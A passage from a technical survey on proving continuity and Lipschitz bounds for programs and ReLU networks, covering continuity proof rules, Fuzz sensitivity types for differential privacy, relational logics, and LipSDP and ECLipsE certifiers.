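In their 2012 article, Chaudhuri and colleagues report on 13 algorithms chosen because they compute continuous functions. The tool proved continuity for 11 of them, including Bubble Sort, Merge Sort, Selection Sort, three shortest-path algorithms, and Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms, which find the set of edges with the least total weight that connects a whole network. Quick Sort, one of the two failures, computes the same function as the other sorting algorithms, so the failure comes from how its code is written and the limits of the rules. Since all 13 algorithms are continuous, the result measures how often the rules succeed on such algorithms, not how common continuity is in ordinary software.

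The tool also found the exact Lipschitz constant for 9 of the 11. The sorting algorithms have constant 1, which is easy to prove. They do arithmetic on the counters but never on the items, so every number in the output is a copy of a number in the input. Each path therefore has constant 1, and because the program is continuous, so does the program as a whole.

For shortest paths, the Lipschitz constant is N, the number of edges. If every edge becomes longer by 0.1, a route can become longer by at most 0.1 · N. The matrix analysis derives this constant by counting additions. In Dijkstra's algorithm, the update d[v] := d[w] + G(w, v) has a matrix whose rows, for G and d in that order, are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Raising the matrix to the power k gives the rows (1, 0) and (k, 1), so after k updates, a change in the edge lengths can change the distances by at most k times as much. Dijkstra's algorithm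 uses each edge length at most once, so the bound is N.

Bellman–Ford goes through all N edges up to N − 1 times, and the analysis returns N². The algorithm doesn't add up that many edge lengths for any one node, but the matrix records only how many updates might build on each other. *Proving Programs Robust* had reported N, which for 100 edges is 100 instead of 10,000, citing a rule for loops that use each input at most once. The paper does not show how that rule applies to a program that revisits every edge in each round, and the later article gives the weaker N².

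Floyd–Warshall, which finds the distances between all pairs of nodes, fared worst. The best bound obtained was exponential in N³, while the true constant is at most N. Each update adds two entries of the distance table, which can double the bound, and the three nested loops run the update N³ times. The resulting bound is sound but too loose to certify a useful tolerance.

In the 2011 experiments, the proofs for nine textbook algorithms took between 0.1 and 1.5 seconds each on a laptop-class processor, with at most three calls to Z3. These times exclude the researchers' work in rewriting some of the programs by hand into a form the tool could analyse. The researchers also tested the rules on loops that compilers can speed up by skipping some iterations, with a small loss of accuracy. They proved several of these loops robust, including one that samples points in an image to track a person's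 body, but could not do so for others that tolerate skipping just as well in practice. They left large programs to future work.

### Outputs that really do jump

In many cases where the rules fail to prove continuity, the output is in fact discontinuous. The same program may have both continuous and discontinuous outputs. For example, the length of the shortest route varies continuously with the lengths of the roads, but the route itself does not. If two routes are 10 and 10.001 kilometres long, adding two metres to the shorter one changes the shortest route to a different list of roads, while the reported distance rises by only one metre. Likewise, the cost of the cheapest connecting network is continuous in the edge costs, but its set of edges can change abruptly.

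Continuity can also depend on which input changes. In the knapsack problem, each item has a cost and a value, and the task is to find the greatest total value that fits a budget. If there is one item with cost 5 and value 10, a budget of 5 yields a total of 10. If the item's cost rises to 5.001, it no longer fits, and the total falls to 0. A program that solves the problem correctly must therefore be discontinuous in the costs and the budget. But it is Lipschitz in the values, with constant N, where N is the number of items, because changing every value by 0.1 changes the total by at most 0.1 · N. Verifying that the program is robust therefore requires specifying which inputs are uncertain.

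For programs on integers, the easiest way to prove a Lipschitz bound is to treat the integers as real numbers and apply the rules above. This works for Bubble Sort but fails for the earlier example `if x > 0 then x := x + 1 else skip`, which is Lipschitz over the integers but discontinuous over the reals. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that a variant of their analysis avoids this problem by checking a property slightly weaker than continuity, but they give no details.

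The rules can only reject a discontinuous program. Smooth interpretation, a separate technique that Chaudhuri developed with Armando Solar-Lezama, instead analyses a smoothed version of the program. Fuzz, a type system from the same period, proves Lipschitz bounds without comparing branches at their boundaries.

### Control software and floating-point code

Control engineers usually design a controller to be robust and then hand the design to programmers. Majumdar and Saha observed in *Symbolic Robustness Analysis* (2009) that the software may lose this robustness, because two nearby inputs can follow very different paths through it. They call a program robust if input errors up to a fixed size change its output by no more than a set limit. A Lipschitz bound is a stronger guarantee because it covers errors of every size.

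Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their 2011 tool on a fragment of a car's transmission controller that Majumdar and Saha had studied. The fragment selects a gear and sets two pressures based on the car's speed and throttle angle. The tool classified the first pressure as robust, which is trivial because it is always 1,000, and rejected the second as discontinuous. In the code as printed, though, the second pressure is also always 1,000, because every path sets the gear to 3 or 4 and the pressure becomes 1,000 whenever the gear is at least 3. Either the printed fragment omits something or the tool rejected a constant output. The gear does jump from 3 to 4 as the speed passes a limit. This example took 60 calls to Z3 and 8.8 seconds, far more than any of the textbook algorithms.

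The conditional rule can also be used to find jumps. *Continuity Analysis of Floating Point Software* (Bushnell, 2011) describes a tool for this, built at NASA's Ames Research Center. The tool uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of numbers. For each path, it records the condition for taking that path and the formula computed along it. To find where two paths meet, the tool replaces each strict inequality with its non-strict form and combines the two conditions. For the step function, this turns x ≥ 0 and x < 0 into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, which leaves x = 0. The two formulas give 1 and 0 at that point, so the tool reports a jump and can generate tests around it.

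In one of Bushnell's examples, a program returns x + y if x < y and y < 10, x + 10 if x < y and y ≥ 10, and x − y otherwise. The first two formulas agree where y = 10, so crossing that boundary causes no jump. The output jumps everywhere on the line x = y except at (0, 0). An engineer who knows where the jump is can decide whether it is intended more easily than one who has only a failed proof. However, symbolic execution follows paths one at a time, and a loop adds a path for every possible number of iterations. Bushnell applied the tool to selected code from a program that helps keep aircraft apart.

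His slides also describe how the computers of F-22 fighter aircraft crashed in February 2007 when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. In the slides' sketch of the cause, a guard tests whether the longitude has changed by more than one degree. At the date line, the longitude switches between 180 and −180 degrees even though the aircraft has barely moved.

All the proofs of Chaudhuri and colleagues assume exact real arithmetic, but actual programs round their numbers, which can push a value across a guard boundary. *Robustness Analysis of Finite Precision Implementations* (2013) gives a program that returns x + 2 when x is 2 and returns x when x is slightly larger. If the exact value is 2 and rounding turns it into 2 + u for some tiny u, the program should return 4 but returns 2 + u. An analysis of rounding errors that assumes the exact and rounded executions take the same branch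 would miss this error of nearly 2. If the branches agreed at the boundary, taking the wrong one would change the output only slightly. A continuity proof therefore helps against rounding errors too, although it does not bound the errors that accumulate inside each branch.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues handle uncertain inputs and inexact arithmetic together through self-composition, which combines two copies of a program into one. The copies start from inputs that differ by at most a stated amount, and the verifier checks whether execution can reach a state where their outputs differ by more than the allowed amount. This is a standard reachability problem, so existing verification tools can work on it without special rules for continuity.

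## Type systems and relational logics that bound sensitivity

Chaudhuri and colleagues' method needs separate proofs that the program is continuous and that the slope of each path is limited. A type system can produce a Lipschitz bound in a single pass over the code. Types normally describe the kind of data an expression produces, such as a number or a list, and a compiler can check them without running the program. In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, Reed and Pierce (2010) designed a small functional language, later named Fuzz, whose types also limit how far an output can move when an input moves. They call a function c-sensitive if c is a Lipschitz bound for it.

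### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

Reed and Pierce were interested in privacy. If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients over 40, someone who knows the age of every patient except John Doe can work out whether he is over 40. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to the answer. A randomised query q is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases b and b′ that differ in one record and any set S of results,

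Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q(b′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding a patient's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%, for example from 5% to 5.5%.

The noise has to hide the effect of one record, so its size depends on the query's sensitivity. Let c be this sensitivity, the most that one record can change the exact answer. The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at t is proportional to e^(−|t|/k), where k sets the spread. If two exact answers are at most c apart, the densities of the noisy answers differ by a factor of at most e^(c/k). Choosing k = c/ε makes this factor e^ε. For a count, c = 1, so ε = 0.1 requires k = 10.

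An analysis that returns a sensitivity bound of 2 for a count, whose true sensitivity is 1, would double the noise and make the published answer less accurate. If it returned 0.5, the noise would be too small and the privacy guarantee would fail. If it returned infinity, it would not show that any finite amount of noise is enough. A proof that the query is continuous would not help, because it gives no value for the sensitivity bound c.

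Such a query can have bounded sensitivity even if it contains a discontinuous test. The test "age > 40" is a step function of age, but the distance between two databases is the number of records that appear in only one of them, so adding a patient changes the count by at most 1 whatever the test returns. A sum could change much more, because a single record might contain an enormous value. The sum function that Reed and Pierce provide therefore limits each value to the range from −1 to 1 before adding it, which is the clamp with a different lower limit.

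### How Fuzz counts

Every type in Fuzz has a distance. For real numbers it is |u − v|. Fuzz has two types of pair, one whose distance is the sum of the distances between the components and one whose distance is the larger of the two. A typing judgment has the form

x₁ :r₁ τ₁, …, xₙ :rₙ τₙ ⊢ e : σ.

It means that the expression e has type σ, each variable xᵢ has type τᵢ, and the number rᵢ limits how strongly xᵢ can affect the result. If rᵢ is infinite, there is no limit.

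Fuzz gives a variable on its own a sensitivity bound of 1. If an expression adds or subtracts two parts that both use x, Fuzz adds the bounds for x in those parts. If an M-sensitive function is applied to an argument in which x has bound L, Fuzz multiplies them to get M · L. For example, *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2013) applies the 3-sensitive function 3z + 8 to 5x. Since x has bound 5 in the argument, it has bound 15 in the whole expression. Adding bounds can overestimate sensitivity, as it does for x − x, which gets a bound of 2 although it always equals 0.

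The central theorem about Fuzz, called metric preservation, guarantees that these numbers are sound. Let e[u] be the result of running e with the values u₁, …, uₙ for its variables. Then for any other values v₁, …, vₙ,

d(e[u], e[v]) ≤ r₁ · d(u₁, v₁) + … + rₙ · d(uₙ, vₙ),

where each d is the distance for the type in question. With one variable, this is the definition of a Lipschitz bound.

The theorem also states that when the bound is finite, if one run finishes, so does the other. Without this guarantee, a program could leak a secret by never finishing. Suppose an analyst filters a database with a test that loops forever on John Doe's record. The query then finishes only if he is not in the database. To prevent this, Reed and Pierce suggest a time limit for each record or a separate proof that the test always finishes. They consider a theorem that covers only pairs of runs that both finish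 to be much less desirable for privacy.

### Three typings of the clamp

The clamp can be written as a network, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Reed and Pierce list (x + |x|)/2, which is the ReLU, among their examples of 1-sensitive functions, so we can add ReLU to Fuzz as a 1-sensitive primitive. Each term is then 1-sensitive in x, and Fuzz adds the two sensitivities to get a bound of 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Both terms rise when x rises, so their changes partly cancel in the subtraction, but the type system tracks only their sizes.

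The clamp can also be written as max(0, min(1, x)). Taking the minimum or maximum with a constant is 1-sensitive, and x appears only once, so the sensitivity bound for this version is 1 · 1 = 1, which is exact. Fuzz can build both operations from a primitive called cswp, which puts a pair of numbers in increasing order. For example, the first number in cswp(x, 1) is min(1, x).

Fuzz gives the same function an infinite sensitivity bound when it is written as the program "if 0 ≥ x then 0 else if x ≥ 1 then 1 else x". Fuzz treats true and false as infinitely far apart. Two values of x on either side of 0 can be arbitrarily close, so no finite multiple of their distance bounds the distance between the results of the comparison. The comparison therefore has an infinite sensitivity bound in x, and so does the if-statement that uses it. Even "if x ≥ 0 then 5 else 5", which always returns 5, gets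 an infinite bound.

A finite distance between true and false would not solve the problem, because the result of the comparison would still jump. An infinite distance makes the rule for branches simple. *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* (Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the values that decide the branch are a finite distance apart, both runs take the same branch, so Fuzz can check each branch separately. The conditional rule for imperative programs instead compares the branches at the guard boundary. This comparison requires a solver, but it lets the rule prove that the clamp is continuous. Fuzz needs no solver, but it does not check whether the branches agree at the boundary.

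The branches of the step are constants, so a type system that allows a sensitivity of 0 might multiply the comparison's infinite sensitivity by 0. Under the common convention 0 · ∞ = 0, the step would then get sensitivity 0, which is unsound. Azevedo de Amorim, Gaboardi and colleagues (2017) set 0 · ∞ to ∞ in *A Semantic Account of Metric Preservation* and note that the original work on Fuzz had overlooked this point.

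Programmers can often avoid writing a comparison themselves by using a primitive that contains it. Reed and Pierce write insertion sort with the primitive cswp, and Fuzz gives it sensitivity 1 when the distance between two lists is the sum of the differences between their corresponding items. They could also write bitonic sort, which takes time proportional to n(log n)² for n items, but they left open whether faster standard algorithms such as merge sort have a version that Fuzz accepts. Chaudhuri's tool proved merge sort continuous in its usual form.

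### Reasoning about two runs at once

A Lipschitz bound is a statement about two runs of the same program, and relational logics work with both runs directly. A relational judgment has the form

{Φ} P ~ P′ {Ψ}.

It means that whenever P and P′ start in states related by the condition Φ and both finish, their final states are related by the condition Ψ. To bound the sensitivity of a program P with input x and output y, take P′ to be P itself and prove

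{|x₁ − x₂| ≤ d} P ~ P {|y₁ − y₂| ≤ L · d}

for every d ≥ 0, where the subscripts distinguish the two runs. For y := 3x + 8 this holds with L = 3. In a sequence of statements, the final relation of one statement is the starting relation of the next, so the factors multiply as they do in Fuzz.

An if-statement is easy to handle if Φ guarantees that both runs take the same branch, because the proof only has to compare each branch with itself. Otherwise, the proof must also cover mixed cases, where the runs take different branches. For the clamp, let x₁ be the smaller input. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the outputs are 0 and x₂, and x₂ is at most x₂ − x₁. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ ≥ 1, the outputs differ by 1 − x₁, which is also at most x₂ − x₁. If x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1, the outputs differ by 1 and the inputs by at least 1. The proof therefore gives the exact constant, 1, for the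 clamp, which Fuzz cannot bound. For the step, the outputs in the mixed case differ by 1 however close the inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant L exists.

The mixed cases also handle a program that the continuity rules could not, "if x > 0 then x := x + 1 else skip" over the integers. When the runs take different branches, the outputs differ by x₂ − x₁ + 1, which is at most 2(x₂ − x₁) because two different integers are at least 1 apart.

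The relation can record more than a distance. In the clamp's network form, if x₂ is larger than x₁ by d, both ReLU terms rise by between 0 and d, so their difference changes by at most d. Tracking the direction of each change thus lowers the bound from 2 to 1. A relational proof can also allow a fixed error on top of a Lipschitz bound. For example, rounding a number down is discontinuous, but it satisfies |y₁ − y₂| < |x₁ − x₂| + 1.

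These proofs take more work than type checking. With two runs, a single conditional gives up to four combinations of branches, and a loop needs a relation that holds each time both runs return to the top. If the runs can make different numbers of iterations, the proof must also account for one run continuing after the other has stopped. *Fuzzi* (Zhang, Roth and colleagues, 2019) reduces this work by combining a sensitivity type system with a relational logic called apRHL. An expert uses the logic to prove a property of a difficult building block and turns the result into a typing rule, which the type checker can apply automatically in larger programs.

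### Random outputs

A randomised program outputs a probability distribution, so its sensitivity depends on a distance between distributions. Differential privacy uses the max divergence, which is the largest absolute difference between the log-probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcome. A query is ε-differentially private exactly when it is ε-sensitive under this distance.

Under this distance, comparing a value before adding noise is very different from comparing it afterward. A program that returns x without noise puts all its probability on one value, so even two nearly equal inputs produce distributions infinitely far apart. Once the program has added noise, it can use the noisy value in any way without further privacy loss, so Fuzz assigns that value a sensitivity bound of infinity, which permits the comparison. If two private queries use the same data, their privacy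 losses add up.

Many analyses use a weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the right side of the inequality. Fuzz could not express this guarantee as a sensitivity, because δ does not scale in proportion to the number of records that differ. For databases that differ in two records, applying the inequality twice turns ε into 2ε but δ into (1 + e^ε)δ, which is more than 2δ. The underlying measure of difference also violates the triangle inequality, which requires that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

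*Probabilistic Relational Reasoning via Metrics* links two distributions if they satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality in both directions, and defines the distance between any two distributions as the smallest number of links needed to get from one to the other. A query is then (ε, δ)-private exactly when it is 1-sensitive, since databases that differ in one record must give distributions at most one link apart. The same construction turns any reflexive, symmetric relation into a distance, so a type system can prove relational properties. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved this for programs that always finish and left general recursion as an open problem.

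*Induction and Recursion Principles in a Higher-Order Quantitative Logic for Probability* (2025) develops a more general logic for proving distances between probabilistic programs. The logic uses the Kantorovich metric, which depends on how far apart the outcomes are and how likely they are.

### Bounds that depend on data, norms and rounding

The numbers in Fuzz's types are constants, which is awkward for iterative algorithms. One of Reed and Pierce's examples is k-means, which finds the centres of clusters of points. Each iteration computes a noisy sum of the first coordinates in each cluster, a noisy sum of the second coordinates and a noisy count, and each of these three steps has a privacy loss of ε. Two iterations have a privacy loss of 6ε, but Fuzz cannot give a type to a version that takes the number of iterations as an input. Gaboardi and colleagues extended Fuzz to DFuzz, whose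 types can refer to such inputs, so k-means with i iterations can be given a privacy loss of 3iε.

A bound can also depend on the two inputs being compared. The function x² has no finite sensitivity in Fuzz, but between 3 and 3.1 its output changes 6.1 times as much as its input. *From Identity to Difference* (Pistone, 2021) describes a type theory that can express such bounds. Its judgments contain terms for the difference between two values, and a function's derivative turns a difference between inputs into a difference between outputs. Pistone uses it to estimate the error when a program reads a temperature less often than it was designed to.

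Sensitivity bounds also depend on the choice of norm. Fuzz's two pair types correspond to the sum and the maximum of the component distances, while much of the work on networks uses the Euclidean norm. Converting a bound from the sum to the Euclidean norm can multiply it by √n for n inputs. *Bunched Fuzz* (wunder, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, 2023) adds a pair type for each Lp norm, including the Euclidean norm, and lets one program use different norms for different groups of variables. Unlike in Fuzz, distances don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality.

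Metric preservation assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding. Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, presents NumFuzz, whose types record the sensitivity of a function and the rounding error it introduces. If an s-sensitive function receives an input with error a and introduces an error b, the total error is at most s · a + b. In one of Kellison's examples, a function requires an approximation of 2^x with relative error at most 2.17 × 10^−19. The type checker rejects an approximation whose type allows an error of 1.11 × 10^−16. Kellison reports that NumFuzz's error bounds are competitive with those of existing tools and that it often finds them much faster.

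Fuzz and these descendants are functional languages, but most software also overwrites variables. *Forte* (2026) brings sensitivity types to Rust, a widely used language that allows this. Its version of metric preservation compares the stored values of all variables in two runs. Forte also has separate vector types for the sum norm and the maximum norm.

### From typed layers to whole networks

Fuzz's rules are enough to type a network layer, which computes ReLU(Wx + b). For example, suppose the weights map (x, y) to (x + 2y, 3y). In the maximum norm, the first output has sensitivity 1 + 2 = 3 and the second has sensitivity 3, so the pair has sensitivity 3. In the sum norm, x affects the outputs by a total of 1 and y by 2 + 3 = 5, so the pair has sensitivity 5. These are the exact norms of the matrix: the largest sum of absolute weights in a row for the maximum norm, and in a column for the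 sum norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives bounds of this type for matrix multiplication.

Composing functions multiplies their sensitivities, so typing a whole network gives the product of its layers' norms, which is the product bound. For the clamp, in the maximum norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so the bound is again 2.

A tight bound in the Euclidean norm is harder to obtain from separate bounds on the outputs. If a layer maps (x, y) to (x + y, x − y), each output moves at most √2 times as far as the input. Combining these limits gives √(2 + 2) = 2 for the pair, but the true factor is √2. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) avoids this loss by computing the norm of the whole matrix numerically. Its certifier starts from the difference between two classes' rows in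 the last matrix, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did, and multiplies by the norm of each preceding layer. The proof shows that the running product is a valid bound for the layers covered so far. This loop invariant is a form of Fuzz's composition rule. The paper also reports subtle bugs in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues.

Even a correct proof of this kind can fail on a real computer, because rounding makes a network's outputs move in tiny jumps, so the network as executed is not Lipschitz. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic. An attacker who controls the weights can make the certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images. The paper proposes keeping the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounding how far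 rounding can move the outputs for any input in the region, much as NumFuzz separates the two sources of error. It also checks conditions that rule out overflow, where a number is too large for the computer to represent.

Relational verification of networks can avoid multiplying norms. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) uses self-composition, which joins two copies of a network to compare their outputs on any pair of nearby inputs. A classifier with a decision boundary cannot be robust at every input, because nearby inputs on opposite sides of the boundary get different answers. The method therefore requires robustness only where the network is confident. The joined network has twice as many ReLUs, and the verifier may have to split each one into cases.

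In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) study attacks that apply one change to many images. Checking each image separately allows for a different change to each one, so the result can be too pessimistic. Earlier tools accounted for the shared change at the inputs, while their tool, RACoon, uses dependencies between the network's runs on different images at every layer and proves substantially tighter results.

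*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) refines approximate relational analysis by splitting the problem into smaller cases. Its main example is global robustness, which limits how much the outputs can differ for any two inputs within a stated distance of each other. This is weaker than a Lipschitz bound. For example, if inputs up to 0.1 apart must give outputs at most 0.01 apart, a step function of height 0.01 meets the requirement, even though it has no Lipschitz constant.

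## Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant over all inputs

The product bound is the easiest Lipschitz bound to compute for a whole network, because it requires only the norm of each weight matrix. It is also often far too large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes seven papers that criticise it, starting with the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues on small changes that fool image classifiers. In published experiments, the bound has exceeded better estimates by factors from about 100 to more than 10^20. Tighter bounds take more computation, and the amount rises quickly with the number of neurons.

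### What the product bound loses

When the clamp is written as a network, its first weight matrix W₁ is the column (1, 1) and its second, W₂, is the row (1, −1). In the Euclidean norm, which the methods below use, each matrix has norm √2, so the product bound is √2 · √2 = 2, while the true constant is 1.

W₁ stretches every change in the input by √2, but the resulting change always points in the direction (1, 1). W₂ stretches only changes in the direction (1, −1) by √2, and it maps (1, 1) to 0. A network reaches its product bound only if each layer's output changes in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs between the layers can alter this direction. For example, when only the first neuron is active, meaning that its ReLU receives a positive number, they turn (1, 1) into (1, 0), which W₂ maps to 1. But they can't turn (1, 1) into (1, −1), because a ReLU never reverses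 the sign of a change.

The slack comes from combining matrices. Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for almost every square weight matrix followed by one layer of ReLUs. The bound can become loose when a second matrix follows.

The usual method for computing the norm of a large matrix is power iteration, which approaches the norm from below and so can give a value slightly too small to be a sound bound. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above.

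### Why nobody computes the exact constant for large networks

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope on any region.

Suppose the network has one hidden layer and one output. Each active neuron then adds its incoming weight vector, multiplied by its outgoing weight, to the slope. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum over any set of neurons that can be active together. In the clamp, the two neurons contribute 1 and −1. As x increases, first neither neuron is active, then only the first, then both, so the sums are 0, 1 and 0, and the constant is 1. In a network with n hidden neurons whose incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, all 2^n sets of active neurons occur, which is too many to check one by one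 when n is 100.

There is probably no efficient way to compute the Lipschitz constant exactly. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether the constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their proof encodes a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, in the weights of such a network. Finding the longest sum of vectors is a problem of the same kind, because the squared length is a convex quadratic function of the on-off choices, and maximising a convex function is the same as minimising its negative, which is concave.

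The theorem concerns the exact constant in the worst case. Exact methods based on integer programming or case splitting exist, but their running time can grow exponentially. The theorem does not rule out efficient upper bounds, which are enough for a proof of robustness.

### From ReLU slopes to a matrix condition

The relational proof for the clamp lowered its bound from 2 to 1 by tracking the direction of each change. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) used similar information in LipSDP, an automatic method for whole networks.

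Run a network on two inputs that differ by Δx. At some neuron, let Δv be the difference between the numbers that enter the ReLU in the two runs, and Δh the difference between the numbers that leave it. The ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so Δh lies between 0 and Δv. This means that Δh and Δv − Δh never have opposite signs, and so

Δh · (Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only the weaker fact that |Δh| ≤ |Δv|, which would also allow Δh = −Δv.

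With one hidden layer, Δv and Δh are lists with one entry per neuron. The first layer gives Δv = W₁Δx, and the network's output changes by W₂Δh. To show that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound, we need ‖W₂Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². LipSDP gives each neuron i a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for multipliers such that

‖W₂Δh‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ Δhᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all lists Δx and Δh, including combinations that no two runs would produce. For combinations that do occur, the sum over neurons is at least 0, so the first two terms together must be at most 0. That is the inequality we need.

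Let T be the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal. The left side of the condition equals zᵀMz, where z is the list Δx followed by the list Δh and

```
M = [ −ρI      W₁ᵀT       ]
    [ TW₁      W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]
```

The condition is that M is negative semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every z. Since the weights are known, M depends linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ for which suitable multipliers exist is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time. This is compatible with the NP-hardness theorem because the resulting bound can be larger than the true constant. Any ρ and T that satisfy the condition give a valid bound, even if ρ isn't the smallest possible, so a verifier can check the result without trusting the solver.

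The clamp is small enough to solve by hand. Here W₂ᵀW₂ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With both multipliers equal to 1, so that T = I, and with ρ = 1,

```
M = [ −1    1    1 ]
    [  1   −1   −1 ]
    [  1   −1   −1 ]
```

This matrix equals −vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, −1), so zᵀMz = −(Δx − Δh₁ − Δh₂)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore certifies the bound √1 = 1, which is the clamp's true constant.

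We can check the inequality on a pair of inputs. If x moves from 0.5 to 1.5, the first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's by 0.5. The network's output changes by 0.5, and the left side of the condition is 0.25 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.25, which equals −(1 − 1 − 0.5)².

### An unsound version of LipSDP

In their public code, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues describe three versions of the method. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes the program smaller but the bound looser. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, so T is no longer diagonal. They describe LipSDP-Network as the most accurate version, but it is unsound.

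The pair multipliers rely on the fact that, within a single run, if two neurons receive inputs v₁ and v₂, the difference between their outputs lies between 0 and v₁ − v₂, because both apply the same function. LipSDP, however, compares two runs. It requires Δh₁ − Δh₂ to lie between 0 and Δv₁ − Δv₂, where Δ is the change between runs, and this does not always hold. When the clamp's input moves from 0 to 1, both neurons' inputs rise by 1, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. But the first neuron's output rises by 1 while the second's stays at 0, so Δh₁ − Δh₂ = 1.

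The clamp shows how wrong the resulting bound can be. Its two neurons always have Δv₁ = Δv₂, so a pair multiplier of 1/2 adds −(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² to the left side of the condition, which exactly cancels the term for the change in the output. With the other multipliers set to 0, the condition holds for ρ = 0, and the method wrongly certifies that the clamp is constant.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses diagonal multipliers and notes that this avoids counterexamples that Pauli and colleagues had reported. A diagonal T is safe because each multiplier then applies to the change at one neuron, where the inequality always holds. A proof can therefore rely on bounds from LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, but not on one from LipSDP-Network.

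### Why depth makes the program expensive

For a deeper network, LipSDP applies the same inequality to every neuron in every layer and combines the inequalities in one matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for each input and each neuron. A network with 100 hidden layers of 50 neurons has 5,000 neurons, so its matrix has more than 25 million entries. Abdeen and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to solve such a program grows with the cube of the number of neurons. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the computation by about eight.

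Most of those entries are zero, because each layer feeds only into the next. In 2022, Xue and colleagues applied a technique called chordal sparsity to this problem. It uses the pattern of zeros to replace the condition on the large matrix with conditions on small overlapping matrices, each covering a few neighbouring layers. The split doesn't weaken the bound. But neighbouring matrices share entries, so the solver still has to handle all the matrices together, and the number of matrices grows with the network's depth.

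Treating the layers separately would take less computation but would not improve on the product bound. Abdeen and colleagues show that the best certificate for a single layer on its own is the square of its matrix norm, and combining these certificates gives the product bound. To get a tighter bound, a method has to record which directions of change are large after each layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, do this by passing a matrix from one layer to the next. Let Δhₗ be the change in the output of layer l, with Δh₀ = Δx. Starting from M₀ = I, the method finds matrices M₁, M₂ and so on such that

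Δhₗᵀ Mₗ Δhₗ ≤ Δhₗ₋₁ᵀ Mₗ₋₁ Δhₗ₋₁.

Chaining these inequalities gives Δhᵀ M Δh ≤ ‖Δx‖² after the last hidden layer. If W is the final weight matrix, the method then finds the largest F such that F · ‖WΔh‖² ≤ Δhᵀ M Δh for every Δh, and 1/√F is a Lipschitz bound.

For the clamp, let both multipliers equal t. The first step gives

2t(Δh₁² + Δh₂²) − t²(Δh₁ + Δh₂)² ≤ Δx².

The output changes by Δh₁ − Δh₂. For t below 1, the largest possible F is t, so the bound is 1/√t. At t = 1, the left side equals (Δh₁ − Δh₂)². ECLipsE requires the matrix at each step to be invertible, which rules out t = 1, but its bound can come as close to 1 as the solver's accuracy allows.

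At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program to choose the multipliers that work best with the next weight matrix. This choice doesn't account for the layers after that, so the resulting bound can be slightly looser than LipSDP's. However, ECLipsE's memory use doesn't grow with depth, and its running time grows only linearly.

ECLipsE-Fast, from the same paper, replaces each small program with a formula. The formula makes M as large as possible in its weakest direction, regardless of which direction the next layer stretches. For the clamp it gives t = 1/2 and a bound of √2, the geometric mean of the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant.

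### Sizes, run times and tightness

Wang, Seiler and colleagues compared these methods in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) on networks with up to 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Because they were studying controllers, they reported an upper bound on the gain of a feedback system containing the network, rather than the Lipschitz bounds themselves. The gain measures how strongly a disturbance can affect the system's output. In the results below, the calculation uses only the network's Lipschitz bound to describe the network, so a tighter Lipschitz bound gives a tighter bound on the gain.

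| Method for the Lipschitz bound | Gain bound, 100 layers | Gain bound, 5,000 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EP-LipSDP | 7.35 | out of memory |
| ECLipsE | 7.67 | over one hour |
| ECLipsE-GC | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 14.42 | 9.53 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 14.74 | 10.61 |

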